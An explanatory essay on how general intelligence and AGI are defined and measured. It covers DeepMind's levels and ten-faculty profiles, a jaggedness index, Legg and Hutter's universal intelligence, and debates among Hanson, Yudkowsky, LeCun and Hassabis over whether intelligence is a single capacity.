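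Most people would also fail this test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one in eleven would. A system that falls below the median on one faculty is therefore not necessarily less capable than a typical person. The size of the shortfall is more informative, since someone at the 30th percentile for attention can manage most jobs, while a system that pays attention worse than anyone in the sample may not be able to.

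A faculty score can also hide failures, because it combines many tasks. A system could be excellent at deduction and hopeless at analogies and still score respectably for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues suggest statistical models that would be more informative than a plain average, and ask testers to report the uncertainty in each score. Part of that uncertainty arises because a system can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

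Burnell and colleagues do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce reliable profiles. In March 2026, DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues promised results on June 1. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blogger known as zxsimon reports entering one test of metacognition and one of executive functions with a teammate, and winning a track prize for the latter. The contest rewarded test design, so even strong winning entries would not show how any system compares with people across all ten faculties.

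### Measuring unevenness

Two systems with the same level can have very different profiles. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a jaggedness index to measure how uneven a system's performance is across tasks. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The result is the number of standard deviations the system is above or below the human average. They cap it at 3 in either direction so that one extraordinary ability does not dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these capped scores.

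The worked example compares two Google models on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. People averaged 6.24 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the human average.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
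| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tasks and also less jagged, because it improved more at its weaker one. Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method, but too few to show much about the models. The human baselines also differ, since the people who take AIME are far better at mathematics than the average adult. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would presumably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26. The newer model's index would still be lower, but the size of the index depends heavily on which people are used as the baseline.

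If human scores follow a normal distribution, the system with ten scores has an average of 0.72, equivalent to about the 76th percentile, and an index of 1.13. The average doesn't show that nine in ten skilled adults would beat the system on one of the tasks. The index doesn't measure how well a system performs, so a system at the 10th percentile on every task would score 0, which means its performance is perfectly smooth.

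Morris and colleagues therefore want people to read the index alongside the AGI level, which they describe as a "floor" of general capability with spikes rising above it. The word "floor" is slightly misleading, because a system only has to reach a level on most tasks and can fall below it on the rest. They suggest that a very jagged system may complement human workers, who remain better at some parts of the job, while a smoother one may replace them quickly once it becomes cheap enough. They also think that spikes in particular fields could transform society well before the floor reaches AGI.

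### Where Legg places current systems

Legg described a three-stage scale in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

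Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Astra's results are strong on the ability that "Levels of AGI" calls essential. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's other results are harder to place on DeepMind's scales because they measure the share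 of problems solved rather than how Astra compares with people. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, but neither score shows whether Astra is above the median.

Legg disagreed with Brockman and Huang in an interview with the Financial Times. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. He said Astra could do some impressive things but did not meet even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. The interview coincided with the launch of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps lead and which studies the effects of AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the company believes AGI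 is close.

Morris and colleagues matched the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with Exceptional AGI. They matched Legg's own older definition with Competent AGI, two levels lower. A system could therefore fall short of OpenAI's standard and still be a minimal AGI. Legg evidently does not think that Astra is a minimal AGI, since he kept his forecast for reaching that level at 50 percent by 2028.

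## Do these definitions imply that intelligence is a single capacity?

These definitions do not imply that intelligence is a single capacity. Universal intelligence, "Levels of AGI" and the ten-faculty profile are all based on what a system does, not how it does it, and two systems can produce the same results in completely different ways. The table checks each definition against three claims that psychologists tend to conflate in their debates.

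| | Does it give one score? | Must scores on different tasks rise together? | Must one mechanism produce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | Yes | No | No |
| "Levels of AGI" | One level, in one of two columns | No | No, but a general system must be able to learn new skills |
| Cognitive profile | No, it gives ten | No | No |

Scoring intelligence with a single number does not fully commit Legg and Hutter to the view that it is a single capacity. They said a good test of intelligence should provide "a scalar value, or perhaps a vector", meaning one number or a list of numbers, depending on one's view of intelligence. They also welcomed a remark by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, which they took to mean that intelligence is "a very general ability that affects many kinds of performance". This sounds like a single capacity, but they also thought that intelligence could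 be the effect of many different capacities, including some that humans lack. Their formula fits this second view better, since it has no term for anything inside the agent.

### Results without a mechanism

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that answers every question by looking it up in an enormous table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed messages, yet it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that Block could make the same objection to Υ, or to any other test of outward behaviour. They reply that an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and that they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

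Nobody could build the table, because it would be too large. If an environment can send ten signals in each round, a table covering 100 rounds needs about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't answer Block, who was asking what the word "intelligence" means. Dowe and Hajek suggested excluding such tables by requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would make the definition depend partly on how the machine works. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

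Legg and Hutter are wary of using IQ tests on machines. A computer might have a separate algorithm written for each common type of IQ question, such as shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. Legg and Hutter warn that such a machine could get a respectable score and be "next to useless" at anything else. Psychologists can assume that a person doesn't work this way, which is partly why human IQ scores are informative. Adding more kinds of question would help, but someone would have to choose them.

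Morris and colleagues made "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles, so a system could qualify as an AGI without thinking or understanding as people do. Burnell and colleagues take the same position and apply it to products with many parts. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, because companies often keep their systems' inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They also note that the human brain has modules.

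Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, which they consider a drawback. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, show how large the effect can be. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events online, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues would settle such cases test by test and give the people in the comparison group the same tools.

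A system that passes each request to one of a thousand specialised programs could therefore have the same cognitive profile as a system with one shared mechanism. Keeping the test questions private would not reveal the difference, because it stops a system from memorising answers but not from using a separate program for each faculty. The tests of problem solving and social cognition are harder to pass this way, since they require several faculties to work together, but separate programs could still pass them if something coordinated the programs. The two systems might then improve at very different speeds, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

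### How well could a collection of specialists score?

A collection of specialists could come very close to the highest possible Υ. The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments have nearly all of the total weight. Suppose there is one environment of each length, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The ten simplest have all but 1/1,024 of the total weight. Since no environment can give a total reward of more than 1, all the others together can add less than 0.001 to any agent's score. An agent that does as well as possible over those ten will therefore come within 0.001 of AIXI, however badly it does elsewhere.

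The real list would be far longer, and because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no program can compute the required length in general. But the principle holds for any margin. An agent could therefore have a nearly perfect Υ and fail at most of what people care about, if those tasks are complex enough to fall in the last thousandth of the weight.

The specialists have a problem, however, because nobody tells an agent which environment it is in. Suppose two environments each have a weight of 1/8 and look identical at first. Pressing the left button is rewarded in one, and pressing the right button is rewarded in the other. A correct press gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

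| Agent | Reward if left pays | Reward if right pays | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Presses left, then switches if it earns nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Knows in advance which button pays | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The agent in the last row already knows which environment it is in. An agent that has to find out can score at most 0.1875, and only by using the result of the first press to decide what to do next. With ten environments instead of two, the agent has to keep track of which ones are still possible, judge how likely each is, and sometimes choose an action to gain information. This is AIXI's calculation applied to a short list of environments. This ability is general because every specialist depends on it.

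This requirement is the closest Υ comes to implying a single capacity, but it only constrains behaviour. A look-up table could meet it by listing the right move after every possible history, because whoever wrote the table would already have made the inferences. A set of specialists could also meet it if each one took over when it detected signs of its own environment, with no central component deciding which one acts.

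The skill-learning condition in "Levels of AGI" is harder for a fixed collection of specialists to meet. The environments in Υ never change, so a designer could in principle prepare for the ones that matter. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep inventing new tasks, and a designer cannot write a specialist for a task that nobody has thought of yet. Testers could show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Once testers struggle to find any, Morris and colleagues would treat the remaining failures as too unusual to matter in practice.

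A system that passed would need a way to acquire skills it did not start with, but it could still do most of its work with modules. For instance, one program might write a specialised program for each new task. Each skill would then have its own program but come from the same learner, so improving the learner would speed up learning of every future skill without improving any existing one.

### Hanson's "betterness"

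Robin Hanson argues against treating intelligence as one thing, because people can measure a total even if it has no single cause. He made the argument in "The Betterness Explosion", an essay that *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* dates to June 21, 2011. People want better cars, bridges and cakes, and can often agree on which of two is better, so someone might imagine a grand theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once, including the ability to make further improvements. Hanson thinks a comprehensive theory of intelligence is about as plausible. He allows that such theories can exist, but doubts that they would add much power.

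Like the decathlon totals, the analogy shows that a score is not evidence of a common cause. It gives weaker support to the claim that intelligence has no common cause. Nobody has found a process that improves both bridges and cakes, but one brain can learn chess, French and carpentry, and those skills could easily share mechanisms. An analogy can't settle whether they do, because that depends on how brains and computers work.

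Hanson also distrusts the concepts that people on Yudkowsky's side use to describe intelligence. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) argues for relying on concepts that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful, which in the case of sudden growth are mainly concepts from economics. Yudkowsky prefers "optimization power", the ability to bring about outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. Kaj Sotala points out in *AI-Foom Debate Summary* that this closely resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, since an agent choosing at random would rarely find the actions that earn a high reward.

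The resemblance supports Hanson on one point. Yudkowsky counts evolution as having optimization power because it has produced cats and humans, which blind chance would almost never do. But evolution has no brain and cannot reason. If both evolution and a human engineer can have this power, we can infer very little from it about how its possessor works internally.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argues that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. His main example is chess, which he says people play badly because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves.

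Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it has to learn. He uses "general" to mean that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both roughly meet this standard. He also finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

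Hassabis's distinction is useful, but his standard does not require a single capacity. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and it may use separate programs for chess and payroll. A system that can learn anything in theory could also learn most things too slowly to be useful.

Legg and Hutter's paper on universal intelligence is closer to LeCun's view. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but were unsure about more complex ones. They noted that much of the brain processes information from the human senses, which makes it "quite specialised", and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might have a higher Υ than a person. They thought only experiments could settle the question. So someone can consistently agree with Hassabis that people are extremely general and also believe that people would get a mediocre score on Legg and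 Hutter's measure.

Chess is also a less convincing example than LeCun suggests. Garry Kasparov could compete with Deep Blue while examining only about two moves a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that Kasparov was using large parts of his brain, including areas for vision and planning, that did not evolve for chess. Yudkowsky agrees with LeCun that the brain is inefficient at chess, and says it is far worse at multiplying whole numbers. Legg and Hutter add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

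LeCun developed his position with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). They argue that people can learn only the kinds of task for which evolution prepared them. As an example, they say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. They answer Hassabis by noting that under real limits of time, memory and attention, people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems.

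The fraction matters less than its size suggests. Suppose each problem is to give the right yes-or-no answer for every one of the 1,024 possible settings of ten switches. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such problems, and programs of up to 100 bits can solve fewer than one in 2⁹²³ of them. Nearly all the others are random lists of answers, with no pattern to learn, that nobody has any reason to want. Any finite mind looks narrow if every problem counts equally, but Υ gives each of these random lists almost no weight.

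Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition and the one in "Levels of AGI" "not feasible". They cite the No Free Lunch theorem against Υ, as Bruce Edmonds had done. Legg and Hutter's answer about unequal weights still applies. Goldfeder and colleagues' newer argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better.

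This argument assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, which is true only if the skills are separate. If many tasks use one mechanism, energy used to improve it benefits all of them. Even separate skills don't need equal shares, since a system could devote half its energy to the most important task, a quarter to the next, and so on. The argument is stronger against a definition that requires top performance on every task, but Υ is a scale that gives even a random agent a score.

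Goldfeder and colleagues also object that Legg and Hutter's measure rewards ability over adaptability, which is only partly right. An agent starts each environment without knowing the rules, so it usually has to learn them to earn much reward. Legg and Hutter say that Υ reflects how quickly an agent learns from data, though not how much computation it uses.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any important task people do and could also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. Their emphasis on adaptation puts them closer to Hassabis than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both sides think people are impressively good at acquiring new skills, but they disagree about how far this ability extends and whether to call it "general". An ability to learn many different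 skills could itself be a shared mechanism, even if each resulting skill is specialised.

*general intelligence* uses an example to suggest why learning separate skills might not be enough. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. To do the same, a system with one module for hives and another for dams would need something that could use the contents of both.

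### When scores rise together

Newer AI models often beat older ones on many tests. For example, Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in both mathematics and visual reasoning. A statistician with enough models and tests could look for a general factor, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. But AI models differ in ways that make such a factor easy to produce.

Differences in the money and computing power behind each model can make scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose many companies each build ten separate programs for ten different tasks, with no shared code or data, and richer companies spend more on all ten. Each program's score is the effect of its company's budget, which has a variance of 4 across companies, plus luck, which has a variance of 1. Scores on any two tasks will then correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and a single factor will account for 82 percent of the variation in the ten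 scores. That is well above the 40 to 60 percent typical of *g* in people, even though improving one of these programs would not improve the other nine. If every company had the same budget, the correlations would disappear.

Training data could have a similar effect. A larger body of text is likely to contain more chess games, medical advice and computer code, so a model trained on it may improve at all three without applying what it learned about one to the others. Faster hardware could also raise many scores at once if the tests were timed. Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately from the ten faculties partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

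Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They could train one of two identical copies of a model further in chess, then test both on medicine and law. If the chess training improved the other skills, that would show the skills have something in common, which correlations alone could not establish. If it didn't, chess would look more like a module, at least for that kind of training. Researchers could also disable part of a model and see which abilities it lost, much as neurologists learn from brain injuries. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, the ability to learn skills through practice and the ability to learn facts can be impaired separately.

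Experiments like these examine processes, which DeepMind's definitions deliberately leave out. But in a footnote to their principle of "capabilities, not processes", Morris and colleagues say that advances in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI.
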